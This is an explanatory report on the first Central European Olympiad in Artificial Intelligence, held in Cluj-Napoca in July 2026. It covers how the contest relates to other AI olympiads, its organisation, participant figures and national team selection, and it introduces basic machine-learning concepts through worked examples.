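# The 2026 Central European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence in Cluj, Romania

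## What the Cluj olympiad was and how it differs from the world olympiads

The Central European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (CEOAI) is a contest in which high school students build machine-learning models, which are programs that learn a task from examples. The first edition ran from 14 to 19 July 2026 at Babeș-Bolyai University in Cluj-Napoca, Romania. Countries sent teams of four, but *Premieră pentru România. Olimpiada internațională de AI, la Cluj* (Cornea, 2026) reported from the opening ceremony that students competed individually. Over two days, each student wrote code and trained models for a personal score. *Romania’s Cluj to host first edition of Central European Olympiad* (Fodor, 2025) announced the olympiad as an annual competition.

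The ceremony took place on Wednesday 15 July, the second day of the event. The first page of Babeș-Bolyai University's *Programme* (2026) gives the event's dates as 14 to 19 July. Babeș-Bolyai University's *Central-Eurpean Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the host faculty, gives 13 to 18 July, but the faculty wrote it while the event was still being planned.

Part of the Romanian press gave the contest a broader name. On the day of the ceremony, Cornea reported in the newspaper Cotidianul that Romania was hosting "the international AI olympiad" for the first time, and used the abbreviation CEOAI only further down. *Cluj-Napoca devine capitala europeană a Inteligenței Artificiale* (Lupu, 2026), published in the same newspaper two days earlier, had the right name in its headline. The organisers consistently used the name CEOAI, both in the *Comunicat de presă* (2026) from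 the host, Babeș-Bolyai University, and in the education ministry's account of the results, reported in *Romania wins one gold, seven silver medals at first Central European Olympiad* (Dumitrescu, 2026).

The Cluj event was separate from the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), whose 2026 edition began in Astana, Kazakhstan, two weeks after the Cluj event ended. Cornea's wording is somewhat understandable, since delegations came from as far away as Puerto Rico and the United Arab Emirates. "First time in Romania" is true but uninformative, because this was the first CEOAI held anywhere. Romania has not yet hosted either of the two world olympiads in AI.

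The Cluj event also goes by two other names. The Ukrainian federation that sent the winning contestant calls it the European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, with "Central European" as an alternative, in UOI's *Європейська ШІ 2026* (2026). RKB's *Prvý ročník Európskej olympiády v AI (EUROAI)*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz, shortens that to EUROAI and gives Serbia as the host for 2027 and Czechia for 2028. But in April 2026 IOAI (2026) congratulated Serbia on winning the right to host the *first* European Olympiad in AI (EOAI) in 2027. The shared country and year and the similar name suggest a single contest. If so, IOAI does not count Cluj as its first edition, although the people who competed there do. Serbia may instead be hosting two events, and nothing published so far rules that out.

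### Four contests with similar names

The oldest related olympiad is the Central European Olympiad in Informatics (CEOI), which is not about AI. Romania started it in 1994, also in Cluj, according to Stiripesurse's *Team Romania wins one gold, two silver medals at Central European Olympiad*. By CEOI's own history, it has taken place every year since, with the member countries taking turns as host. Each country sends up to four contestants with a leader and a deputy, and the contestants work individually over two days, according to CEOI's *Central-European Olympiad in Informatics*.

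The tasks differ from those of an informatics olympiad, which poses algorithmic problems such as finding the shortest route through a network within a limit on time and memory. The answer is right or wrong, and a good program gets it right every time. In an AI olympiad, usually no program gets everything right. The contestant's model makes predictions about new data, and the judges measure how good they are. CEOAI borrowed CEOI's teams of four and two-day format, and was founded in the same city, but its tasks are of this second kind. The Ukrainian federation calls it the "younger sister" of CEOI. At the opening, Bogdan Miron, a member of the contest's international committee, told the students that they were its founders and not its guests.

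IOAI began in Bulgaria in August 2024, with 41 teams from 32 countries and territories (IOAI, 2024). The 18 December 2024 announcement that gave those figures also named Abu Dhabi as host for 2026, with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in charge. Beijing hosted the second edition in 2025. In a letter published on 21 March 2026, Elena Marinova, the chair of IOAI's board, told member countries that the 2026 olympiad would move to Astana and keep its dates, 2 to 8 August (IOAI, 2026). Her reason was the contestants' safety after "the recent developments in the Middle East"; she named no particular event. She wrote that IOAI and the Abu Dhabi university had made the decision jointly, and that ease of travel, government support and the readiness of the local team were also factors in choosing Astana. An older IOAI page, *2026 United Arab Emirates*, still lists Abu Dhabi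 as the venue, which explains why the wrong city keeps appearing.

The Astana contest was longer than the one in Cluj and had more parts. The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026) describes two individual rounds of six hours each, compared with five hours a day in Cluj. Students had a month at home to work on three preparatory tasks that did not count, and the first round built on them. Astana also held a team robotics competition, which ended with the finalists' code running on physical machines.

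The International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO), the second world competition, started barely a month after the first. The Saudi Data and AI Authority set it up with two research centres that work under the auspices of UNESCO, according to ITU's *International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*. One of them, the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) in Ljubljana, reported that 90 students from 25 countries met in Riyadh from 8 to 12 September 2024 (IRCAI, 2024). The second edition was not held until February 2026. It had a theoretical round in mathematics, logic, physics and data science, followed by a practical round on sustainability problems, according to IRCAI's *IAIO 2026 Successfully Concluded* (2026). IRCAI's director, John Shawe-Taylor, is also the president of IAIO.

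| Contest | First edition | 2026 edition | What contestants do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEOAI | Cluj, July 2026 | Cluj, 14–19 July | Build models individually, two days of five hours | Cornea, RKB |
| IOAI | Burgas, August 2024 | Astana, 2–8 August | Build models individually, two days of six hours; separate team contest | The Times of Central Asia |
| IAIO | Riyadh, September 2024 | Ljubljana, 23–27 February | One theoretical and one practical round | IRCAI |
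| CEOI | Cluj, 1994 | Ljubljana, 5–10 July | Solve algorithmic problems individually, two days | CEOI's *Central European Olympiad in Informatics 2026* |

The full names of IOAI and IAIO consist of the same words in a different order, and even the organisers have mixed them up. In August 2024 IOAI ran a headline about the "First International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad in Burgas", which is IAIO's name. A month later SDAIA (2024), the Saudi authority, headed its release on the Riyadh contest "First International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence", which is IOAI's name. The looser label "World Artificial Intelligence Olympiad" is also ambiguous, because VietNamNet used it for the Ljubljana contest and Embassy of Serbia in Kazakhstan's *Representatives of the Embassy of the Republic of Serbia Visit the Serbian* (2026) used it for Astana. The city and month show which olympiad a text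 is about, but a mention of UNESCO does not, since both have its backing.

### Whose standards the Cluj contest followed

The mix-up matters for Cluj because the sources tie CEOAI to both world olympiads. The first announcement, IOAI's *Central European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), promised challenges "aligned with" IOAI standards and two days of practical work patterned on IOAI's. In February 2026, IOAI's *Regional Olympiads in Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) listed the event among contests "under the supervision" of IOAI. After the contest, however, the Ukrainian federation wrote that the organisers had followed IAIO standards.

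Other evidence suggests that this was not a slip of the pen, though people often swap the abbreviations IAIO and IOAI. Shawe-Taylor, IAIO's president, was a guest at the opening ceremony, and the host faculty announced that Romania would use the same platform to select its team for IAIO 2027. In April, IOAI's newsletter listed CEOAI among the "subregional" contests, a level below the regional ones. In the May edition, IOAI (2026) named three subregional contests, and CEOAI was not among them.

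It seems more likely that the Cluj organisers dealt with both bodies from the start, and that the link to IOAI loosened later, than that they switched from one to the other in the spring of 2026. The May list opens with the word "including", so it may be incomplete. The faculty's notice, with its superseded dates, probably belongs to the early planning, when IOAI was still advertising the event as its own. Neither side has given a public reason.

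The contest's format was closer to IOAI's. Agerpres' *Over 200 students from 32 countries participate in Central European Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the university's opening-day promise in English as "theoretical and practical tests". That would have suited IAIO, which has a separate theory round, but RKB's account from after the event lists three tasks on each of the two days and no theory paper. Being "aligned" with a set of standards is also weaker than adopting a rulebook. The five-hour day in Cluj already differed from the six hours in Astana, so an IOAI rule is not evidence that Cluj had the same rule.

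### The terms a machine-learning contest uses

Contestants in Cluj made programs much smaller than ChatGPT, although Miron told Cornea that the students "don't use ChatGPT" but create it. A company needs months and thousands of specialised chips to train a system like ChatGPT, while a contestant had five hours for three tasks. Cornea gives the example of a program that estimates from an X-ray whether a patient may have cancer. The explanation below uses that example, with invented numbers, to introduce the vocabulary.

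Suppose the organisers have 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show a tumour, and a doctor has labelled every one. They give the contestants 800 X-rays with their labels and keep back the other 200.

A **model** is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. The X-ray goes in as a long list of brightness values, x₁ to xₙ, one for each pixel. The simplest model multiplies every value by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum s into the range from 0 to 1:

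s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The contestant reads p as the probability of a tumour. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, chains many such steps and may have millions of weights.

**Training** is the search for good weights. At first the weights are arbitrary and the predictions are worthless. For each X-ray, the training program compares p with the doctor's label and computes a penalty, which is −ln p if there is a tumour and −ln(1 − p) if there is none. If the patient does have a tumour, the penalty is about 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The program then shifts every weight slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this thousands of times.

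Judging the result requires a single number, the **metric**. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor metric here, though it is the obvious choice. Of the 200 X-rays that the organisers kept, 20 show a tumour. A program that answers "healthy" every time is right in 180 cases, so it reaches 90 per cent accuracy without finding any tumours. A useful model that finds 15 of the 20 tumours and raises 5 false alarms scores only slightly higher, at 95 per cent. A careful task author would pick another metric, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of tumours found (15 of 20) with the share of alarms that were justified (also 15 of 20). The useful model then scores 0.75, and the program that always answers "healthy" scores 0.

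That lazy program could serve as the **baseline**, the simple solution that organisers supply with a task and whose result marks the bottom of the scoring scale. Baselines in real contests are usually a bit better, but contestants still earn points for how much their models improve on them.

The main risk in training is **overfitting**. A network with millions of weights can memorise 800 pictures. It may learn that the image with a scratch in the lower left corner belongs to a patient with a tumour, which is true but doesn't help diagnose the next patient. Its penalty on the training images falls towards zero while its answers on new images get worse. To detect this, the contestant trains on only 600 of the labelled X-rays and checks each version of the model on the other 200, called the **validation set**.

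Checking too often also makes the validation set unreliable. If fifty versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 90 per cent, chance alone moves each version's measured accuracy on 200 images by about two points either way. If their errors were independent, the highest-scoring version would look four or five points better than it is, and a contestant who submitted it would be selecting for luck. The final score therefore comes from a **test set**, the 200 X-rays whose labels the contestants never see.

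Six hundred images are very few for learning what a tumour looks like. A contestant can compensate by using a **pretrained model**, which somebody else has already trained on other data, perhaps millions of ordinary photographs. The network has never processed an X-ray, but its early steps already respond to edges, textures and shapes, which are much the same in all images. The contestant keeps those steps unchanged, replaces the network's last step, and trains only the replacement. This means training a few thousand weights instead of millions, which takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

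## How the olympiad was organised

Babeș-Bolyai University hosted the Cluj olympiad through its Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science. Its two partners were the Romanian education ministry and Nitro, an association that promotes AI and runs the platform the contest used. Lupu also lists the Cluj County School Inspectorate as a supporter and says the contest was Romania's idea.

In their announcements, the organisers did not say who wrote the tasks. At the older informatics olympiad, CEOI, a scientific committee of experts from the host country prepares the tasks well before the event and keeps at least two in reserve. The team leaders of all the countries meet as a General Assembly and can reject a task, which the committee then replaces with a spare. Cluj had an international committee that included Miron, but it is not clear whether it chose the tasks.

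### Who could enter

A host first has to settle which organisation may send a team for each country, since two rival associations could otherwise both send one. Olympiads do this through accreditation. According to IOAI's *Accreditation*, an organisation applies on a form, and the IOAI board decides whether to recognise it as its country's official representative. Under IOAI's *Regional Olympiads in AI*, an accredited organisation can also enter regional and subregional olympiads. The board of such an olympiad may provisionally admit an unaccredited organisation, but that organisation loses its place as soon as IOAI accredits another one from the same country.

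In December 2025 IOAI announced that nine countries already had accreditation for the Cluj olympiad. It asked other delegations to fill in the olympiad's own form, on the event's homepage, soon so that the host could plan accommodation. This sounds more like registration than vetting. It is also unclear whether IOAI's policy still applied to Cluj by July, because IOAI wants every olympiad in its system to appear on its website, and by October 2026 the Cluj event was missing from the subregional contests listed next to the policy.

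Accredited countries could set up their own competitions on the Nitro platform to train students or choose a team. Romania held its national selection on a Nitro site, so its contestants knew the system. The offer mattered for fairness because it let other countries give their students the same practice.

Countries outside Europe could also send guest teams, and students could take part unofficially online. The December announcement presented the event as an extra international contest for Europeans and as practice for IOAI for everybody else. Guest delegations from outside Europe attended the opening, and RKB reports that some contestants competed only online.

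### Venue and programme

The opening ceremony took place in Babeș-Bolyai University's Auditorium Maximum on the morning of 15 July. The university's programme set aside ten minutes for a scientific and technical briefing about the competition and forty for a parade in which each delegation came forward with its flag. According to Cornea, the audience was about to sit down after the Romanian anthem when the European one began.

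The contest took place in the computer laboratories of CREIC, a regional centre for the creative industries on the edge of the city. Lupu dates the closing gala to 18 July, and the Ukrainian federation's report of the results carries the same date, so the two contest days were probably 16 and 17 July.

The December announcement and the July press release give different web addresses for the platform. Both belong to Nitro, and the one in the July release is also used for Romania's national selection, so the organisers may have moved the contest from one Nitro site to another.

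Agerpres lists workshops, mentoring sessions, talks by researchers and meetings with people from technology companies alongside the contest. In its early notice, Babeș-Bolyai University also promised "thematic sections" on AI in health, the environment, education and ethics. These do not appear in the July release, and the organisers may have dropped them or worked the themes into the tasks.

The speakers at the ceremony included a presidential adviser, the prefect, the mayor Emil Boc and the dean of the host faculty. The rector, Daniel David, said that the olympiad would help to train specialists in a strategic field, and that as a minister he had supported the teaching of AI in schools and universities. According to a Babeș-Bolyai University release carried by the national news agency, he added that the development of AI must go together with responsibility and clear ethical principles.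 Miron told Cornea that the point was for young people to shape the changes that AI brings instead of only watching them. According to Lupu, the organisers also wanted to bring Romanian education into line with international standards in AI.

### How many students took part

The published figures range from 90 students to more than 200, and from just over 20 countries to 32.

| Source | Figure | What it probably counts |
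|---|---|---|
| Babeș-Bolyai University | Over 200 students, 32 countries | Everyone in the delegations, including adults |
| Cornea | Over 100 students, 30 countries | Students at the opening ceremony |
| Dumitrescu, from the ministry | More than 90 contestants, over 20 European countries, plus invited delegations | Ranked contestants, with guests separate |
| UOI | 94 contestants, 24 countries | Ranked contestants |
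| RKB | 90 students, more than 20 countries | Ranked contestants, rounded, some of them online |
| Lupu | 21 countries | Countries expected at an earlier stage |

The third column is inferred, but it can be checked against the size of a team. If each of 32 countries sent four students, there were 128 contestants. Romania won eight medals, so it had more than four contestants, and a second Romanian team would bring the total to 132. The total could have exceeded 200 only if many other countries had also sent extra teams, and nobody has reported that.

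The figure makes more sense if it includes adults. RKB describes a delegation as four contestants and two leaders, and 32 delegations of six come to 192 people. Romania's additional contestants and a few observers would take the number past 200. Whoever wrote the university's press release probably mistook a count of everyone in the delegations for a count of "students".

The best figure for the number of ranked contestants is 94. It is the only exact figure, and UOI gives it twice, the second time by saying that the winner finished ahead of 93 others. It is also consistent with the ministry's "more than 90" and with the team size, since 24 full teams would have 96 members.

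Eight countries were in the parade but not in the Ukrainian count. They were probably the guests from outside Europe, whom the ministry mentions separately. Eight full guest teams would add 32 students, bringing the total to 126, which would agree with Cornea's "over 100" in the hall. Some of the eight may have sent only observers. The number of students who competed in the laboratories is harder to determine, because RKB's 90 includes online participants and the 94 may too.

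Lupu's figure of 21 countries appeared in an article published two days before the ceremony. The article still gave the event's old dates, so the figure probably also comes from before the dates changed.

### Translation, secrecy and supervision

In a contest with two dozen countries, someone has to translate the tasks from English into languages such as Slovak, Ukrainian and Greek. The available people who know both the language and the subject are usually the team leaders, who want their own students to win. A leader who sees the tasks early could pass them on to those students or add a hint to the translation.

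The rules IOAI (2025) wrote for its Beijing olympiad show how a host can deal with this, but they did not apply in Cluj.

In Beijing the translation session began three hours before each contest. The host gave every leader a laptop with the English tasks and access to a translation website, but no other internet access. If the website did not support a language, the organisers gave the leader a translation by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to correct. Leaders who shared a language could work together.

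During the session the leaders were in quarantine and could not use phones or other means of communication. They also signed a non-disclosure agreement. They got their phones back at the end of the session but had to keep the tasks secret until the contest was over, and IOAI could disqualify a team whose leader disclosed them.

The contestants were not quarantined and could use their own devices until they entered the hall. If a translation session finished early, leaders and students could therefore contact each other by phone. The only safeguards were the signed promise and the threat of disqualification. Starting the session so late left little time between its end and the contest, which was probably the main advantage of the three-hour rule.

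CEOI (2025), the informatics olympiad that Cluj hosted a year before the AI contest, used a different timetable. Leaders began translating at 19:30 the evening before the first contest day, and the contest started at 9:00 the next morning. This gave translators more time, but they also knew the tasks overnight.

IOAI dealt with hints in the translations by making all the translations public. Each student could read the English original on screen and had all the translations on paper. The leaders received one another's versions as soon as the contest started, and IOAI promised to publish them afterwards. If a Slovak leader added a helpful sentence, a Czech leader could therefore notice it. Penalties applied even if someone discovered the hint after the contest.

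Inside the hall, the organisers monitored every laptop screen in real time and kept a recording. Contestants could bring a small mascot and earplugs, but no phone, earphones, calculator, book or storage device. Medical equipment was exempt. If a glucose meter, for example, needed a phone connection, a trained volunteer in the hall looked after the phone. Contestants could ask about unclear tasks, preferably with yes-or-no questions, and the scientific committee shared any substantial answer with everyone so that no student gained an advantage by asking.

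It is not known whether Cluj did any of this, because the university, the ministry and the delegations that reported on the contest did not describe how they translated the tasks or supervised the students. In 2025 Fodor reported that the organisers had adapted their rules from established science olympiads. Cluj therefore probably held some kind of translation session and supervised the students, but we cannot infer which version it chose because the IOAI and CEOI timetables differ considerably.

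Online participants would have been the hardest to supervise, because staff at CREIC could only watch contestants in the laboratory, and a recording of one screen would not show a second computer beside it. The December announcement treated online entries as unofficial. The organisers did not explain the decision, but the difficulty of supervision would be a good reason for it. If RKB is right that the 90 contestants included some who took part only online, the distinction between official and unofficial entries may have been less strict in practice.

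### Costs, sponsors and the board

The organisers gave no budget in their announcements and did not mention a participation fee. For comparison, under the regulations of the informatics olympiad (CEOI), teams pay for their journey and the host pays all local expenses, while observers and other accompanying people pay for their own stay. The host may also charge guest countries a fee, and usually does.

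The AI contest seems to have had a similar arrangement, since the host planned the accommodation and the Ukrainian federation found a sponsor, the investment firm Citadel, for its team's trip. These details don't show who paid the hotel bills, or whether the team from Puerto Rico had to pay a fee.

The olympiad itself may have had two commercial sponsors. The ceremony programme lists speakers from Computacenter, an IT services company, and Marsh, an insurance broker. It describes each company as a "collaborator", which could mean that it gave money, equipment or staff time.

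The participants also began to set up a permanent organisation. During the olympiad, two Ukrainians won seats on its board: Melisa Galiba, one of Ukraine's team leaders in Cluj, and Anton Tsypko. The Ukrainian federation reported the election but did not say who voted or how many seats there were. The voters were most likely the team leaders, since they form the General Assembly at CEOI.

The board's position will depend on whether the European Olympiad in AI in Serbia, the next host, is also the second edition of the Cluj contest. If so, the Cluj board and a board under IOAI could both have a claim to run it, because IOAI's policy is that a regional olympiad has a regional board.

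## Selecting and preparing a national team

Selection of Romanian students for the Cluj olympiad began with the local round of the national olympiad, ROAI, on the Nitro platform. The round ran from 31 January to 15 February 2026, and 534 students registered, according to the University of Bucharest's *Outstanding results for Romania at the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO)*. A county round followed, then a national round at Genesis College in Bucharest and a training camp, after which the organisers planned to choose the teams.

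Romania's 2025 national olympiad is a better guide to numbers at the later stages. IOAI's *Romania’s National AI Olympiad (ROAI 2025) Kicks Off with Government-Backed Edition* (2025) describes a county round in April with over 400 students and a national round in May, where the best 150 sat a five-hour contest. The strongest then went to a camp in June and took three more five-hour exams, on language, computer vision and the theory of AI. Eight made the team, about one in fifty of those who took part in the county round.

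All rounds took place on Nitro's platform. Contestants could send questions privately, and the organisers published the answers. Ștefan Asandei, who won gold in the national olympiad and later competed in Beijing, said it "pushes us to model real-world data, not just write algorithms".

### How Romania shares out its places

Romania's AI olympiad had two names in 2025, ROAI and ONIA. In 2026 these seem to have been two different olympiads, and it is not clear why Romania needed both. The Romanian Hub for Artificial Intelligence co-organised the national stage of ONIA at Politehnica University in Bucharest from 17 to 20 April (HRIA, 2026). ONIA had the education ministry's support, ranked students in each school year separately and was a qualifier for IOAI. ROAI was a qualifier for CEOAI and for the next IAIO, in Vietnam.

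The team that went to IAIO in February 2026 was selected through the older, single olympiad. According to Tribuna Învățământului's *Elevii români, medaliați la Olimpiada Internațională de Inteligență Artificială de Iarnă*, the organisers chose its four members using the results of the 2025 national round and a further selection at Politehnica. The Next Web's *Romania beat far richer nations at the AI Olympiad* (2026) lists the eight students who went to Astana.

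| Romanian team | Selected through | Students | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOAI, Beijing, August 2025 | 2025 national olympiad | 8 | IOAI |
| IAIO, Ljubljana, February 2026 | 2025 national olympiad and a further selection | 4 | Tribuna Învățământului |
| CEOAI, Cluj, July 2026 | ROAI 2026 | At least 8 | University of Bucharest, Dumitrescu |
| IOAI, Astana, August 2026 | ONIA 2026 | 8 | HRIA, The Next Web |
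| IAIO, Vietnam | ROAI 2026 | Not known | University of Bucharest |

At least 20 Romanians competed in an international AI olympiad between August 2025 and August 2026. None of the four students in Ljubljana was on the Beijing or Astana team, and Romania's gold medallist in Cluj, Emil-Andrei Burloi, did not go to Astana. Romania does let students return, however, as Roland Petrean competed in both Beijing and Astana.

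Romania very probably entered two teams of four in Cluj, since Dumitrescu reported that it won eight medals there. The eight Romanians who competed earlier in Beijing were also split into two teams, according to Informat.ro. Two teams in Cluj is still an inference, because the host could have won eight medals with eight students entered in some other way.

### How other countries choose

Ukraine also has two selections, split between the international contests in the same way as Romania's. The Ukrainian federation's olympiad, announced in UOI's *UOAI 2026*, was the selection for IAIO and CEOAI, while a private education company ran the selection for IOAI. Both countries used one selection for CEOAI and IAIO, which is more evidence that CEOAI was closer to IAIO than IOAI's early announcements suggested.

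In its *Model National AI Olympiad*, Educational Holding A+ calls itself the only organisation that IOAI has accredited in Ukraine. Under IOAI's policy on regional olympiads, the company would have had the right to send the Ukrainian team to Cluj. The federation sent the team instead, so either the company let the federation do so or the Cluj organisers did not apply the policy.

The two Ukrainian selections began very differently. In the federation's first stage, students had two weeks to answer multiple-choice questions using any resources they liked. That would include chatbots, so the stage can't have done much to separate strong students from weak ones. Students registered through Eolymp, a site for programming contests, which probably favoured those who already took part in informatics olympiads.

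The company's route was free and open to anyone aged 14 to 20, including people who had never programmed. The first round covered AI concepts, logic, ethics and the history of AI. Practical tasks didn't begin until the third round. More than 2,200 students took part, according to A+ Education Holding's *Ukraine’s National Team for the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2026*. The best 50 trained together for three weeks, and the company chose four of them based on the training, tests and interviews. An interview can show whether a student will cope with a week abroad, but it is a poor measure of how well the student trains models.

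Portugal has perhaps the widest entry. TreeTree2's *National Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* describes four phases, open to students from the seventh grade upwards:

1. Students take a 45-minute online test at school, with a teacher supervising. They need no programming experience.
2. Those who pass can take an online course in Python and data science. They have to register for it, but they don't have to finish it.
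3. Each student works on a data science problem online, and between 50 and 100 go through.
4. The finalists sit written and practical exams in Lisbon, on computers that the organisers provide. The top ten get an invitation to a further camp.

The course matters because a contest that admits beginners and then tests them on programming will mostly lose them unless somebody teaches them in between. Greece's selection also leads to IOAI, as Portugal's does, but its online first round already consists of machine-learning problems, such as recognising emotions or recommending a film, according to Archimedes' *Applications for the 2nd Greek Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*. Students had three months for four problems, so a determined beginner could learn enough along the way, but the format favours those who already know some machine learning.

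Moldova's national olympiad instead judges team projects, which students develop with mentors from January to May and present to a jury, according to Moldova Live's *Moldova is organizing, for the first time, the National Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*. This format rewards planning and explanation, but it is odd preparation for a contest like the one in Cluj, where each student worked alone under a time limit.

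### What a contestant has to learn

Contestants in Romania are expected to know some programming and machine learning from the first round. The *Programa pentru Olimpiada Academică de Inteligență Artificială* (2025), a syllabus proposed for the 2025–26 school year, lists the topics for four stages (local, county, national and team selection), which match those of ROAI. The final version may differ, and the IOAI has a separate syllabus, but the order of topics is sensible for a beginner.

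Python comes first: loops, lists, functions, classes, and reading text files, tables and images. Then the student learns to prepare data by filling in missing values and putting the columns on a common scale. Scaling sounds like a formality, but some methods fail without it. The method of k-nearest neighbours, for instance, predicts something about a person from the most similar people in the data. Take a 20-year-old who earns 4,000 lei a month, a 60-year-old who earns 4,100 and a 21-year-old who earns 4,500. On the raw numbers, the distance from the first person to the second is

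√(40² + 100²) ≈ 108

and the distance from the first to the third is

√(1² + 500²) ≈ 500

so the program treats the 20-year-old and the 60-year-old as the more similar pair. If the student divides ages by 50 and incomes by 10,000, roughly the range of each, the distances become 0.80 and 0.05, and the two young people are neighbours again.

The local round also includes search algorithms, which can find a route through a maze or a good move in a game. Students from informatics olympiads will know most of these. The rest of the local syllabus is classical machine learning, including logistic regression, the simple model from the X-ray example, and decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the data.

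At the county stage, students learn to combine models. A random forest trains many decision trees on different random samples of the data and lets them vote. Suppose three models are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Voting therefore raises the accuracy to almost 90 per cent. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. The county stage adds clustering, which sorts unlabelled data into groups. (The syllabus puts k-nearest neighbours under this heading, but the method needs labelled examples and belongs with supervised learning.)

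Students also learn simple ways of turning text into numbers at this stage. One is TF-IDF, which multiplies the frequency of a word in a document by ln(N/d), where N is the number of documents and d is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every document gets a weight of zero, because ln 1 is zero. A word that occurs in 10 documents out of 1,000 has its frequency multiplied by about 4.6.

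Students start learning about neural networks at the national stage. They learn backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and several ways of adjusting the weights. They also learn dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting.

The main tool for images is the convolutional network, which slides a small grid of weights, such as three by three, across the picture so that the same nine weights can detect an edge anywhere in it. Students also learn to enlarge a small dataset by adding flipped or cropped copies of the images. The methods they learn for language include Word2Vec, which gives each word a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists, and recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. They also study pretrained models.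 Students in the last two years of school study reinforcement learning as well, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

The syllabus does not mention transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, although the 2025 selection camp covered transformers for images and the fine-tuning of language models. According to the notes at the end, extra topics will be added for the final selection, presumably including transformers. The syllabus also omits interpretability and the security of machine learning. Dumitrescu reported that both came up in the Cluj problems.

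### How two gold medallists prepared

In *În loc să ne temem de AI, mai bine să găsim modalități*, Mărăcine (2026) interviewed Burloi, a 16-year-old at a Bucharest high school that specialises in informatics, for the news site HotNews. According to the part of the interview reprinted in Vremea Nouă's *În loc să ne temem de AI* (2026), he learned to program in middle school, where he tried to make his own video games. He became interested in AI at the start of high school. He had used ChatGPT before then without knowing how it worked.

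He first taught himself from online tutorials and articles and his own experiments, and got more structured training only after qualifying for the national squad. He said that many students at the international olympiads started the same way and that there are plenty of good resources online. He was in tenth grade when the interview appeared in November 2026, and Romanian high school begins with ninth grade, so he probably went from first interest to gold medal in less than a year, though he could already program when he started.

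Burloi said he had to teach himself because schools do not teach AI. Agerpres' *Cluj* (2026) mentions the rector's proposal from his time as minister, which may not have reached most classrooms yet.

Burloi also advised students who use ChatGPT for homework. He told Mărăcine that it is smart to use AI for inspiration or to understand something better, but not to let it think for you.

Roman Mielamud of Ukraine, who won the contest, had a background in informatics. InternetUA's *Український школяр переміг на першій Європейській олімпіаді зі штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that he first entered the national informatics olympiad in ninth grade and did not do very well. He then worked through old olympiad problems in his spare time and trained with a coach. In 2025 he won the Ukrainian AI olympiad. He thought the Cluj tasks depended less on knowing complicated algorithms than on simplifying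 a problem and seeing what could earn partial points, a skill he believed carries over from informatics.

Both medallists could already program when they turned to AI. This suggests a selection like Portugal's, which admits complete beginners in February and holds its final in May, will find more students who are interested in AI than students who can win medals right away. But two medallists are a small sample, and students who tried the same thing and failed do not get interviewed.

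### Computers, coaching and money

Students can read about neural networks online, but they need computing power to practise training them. If a training run takes two minutes on a good graphics processor and an hour on an old laptop, a student with the processor can test thirty ideas in the time it takes to test one on the laptop. Mihai Nan, who coordinates Romania's IOAI team, said the team has far less computing power than those of the leading countries, according to The Next Web. Its eight students still did well in Astana, but the shortage may matter more for students at home who have not yet qualified for any competition.

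Coaching is also uneven. Eight British students had a weekend of lectures and practice papers at King's College, Cambridge, according to CHIA (2026), which helped to run the camp. Romania has trainers who have served on olympiad committees, experience that a country new to the olympiads lacks. The University of Bucharest's *International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* names three trainers of the 2025 team: Nan, Carla Crivoi and Bogdan Miron, who later sat on the international committee in Cluj. Crivoi has since won a seat on IAIO's scientific committee.

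Within Romania, school seems to matter more than region. Four of the eight students in Beijing went to school in Bucharest, three of them at Tudor Vianu, but all four on the Ljubljana team came from other cities. Ten of these twelve students attended a "national college", a title held by many of Romania's most established high schools.

Organisers have responded mainly by providing free training materials and travel. The Romanian syllabus directs students to practice problems on Nitro's platform and to videos, including recordings of courses from earlier national squads. This may have helped. Lorena Danțoș, a silver medallist in the 2025 national olympiad, told an interviewer that reliable resources were hard to find, while Burloi found plenty a year later. Nitro also paid the Romanian team's fees and travel for Ljubljana, and Athena Research Center promises in *2nd Greek Olympiad in Artificial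 Intelligence* to cover travel and accommodation for the four Greek winners. Free training materials can help students qualify, though, while free travel only helps those who already have.

IOAI states that it neither runs nor charges for training camps outside its official programme, and that attending a commercial camp has no bearing on a student's eligibility or selection. Parents may still believe that a paid course buys a place on the team. A camp can help indirectly, since a student who learns something there will probably score higher in the national exams.

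IOAI's Global AI Talent Empowerment (GAITE) programme is meant to help countries with little history in the science olympiads join on an equal footing. According to IOAI's *Contest Rules*, GAITE had its own contest in 2025 alongside the individual and team contests. This presumably lets newcomers compete with others at a similar level. The Cluj organisers did not mention an equivalent in their announcements. Because GAITE supports countries, it does not help a student with an old laptop and no coach in a country like Romania, which has a long olympiad tradition.

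## The tasks and how a contestant solves one

A contest day in Cluj lasted five hours and had three tasks worth 100 points each, RKB reported. That is an average of 100 minutes per task. The informatics olympiad also has three problems in five hours, according to CEOI. Under IOAI's rules for Beijing, students had six hours for two or three tasks, an average of at least two hours per task.

Miron told Cornea that the problems were concrete. Besides the X-ray example, Cornea mentions weather forecasts. Dumitrescu reported that the datasets were completely new to the contestants, so nobody could prepare a solution at home. Contestants in Beijing could prepare more, because the first day's tasks continued ones they had already worked on for a month.

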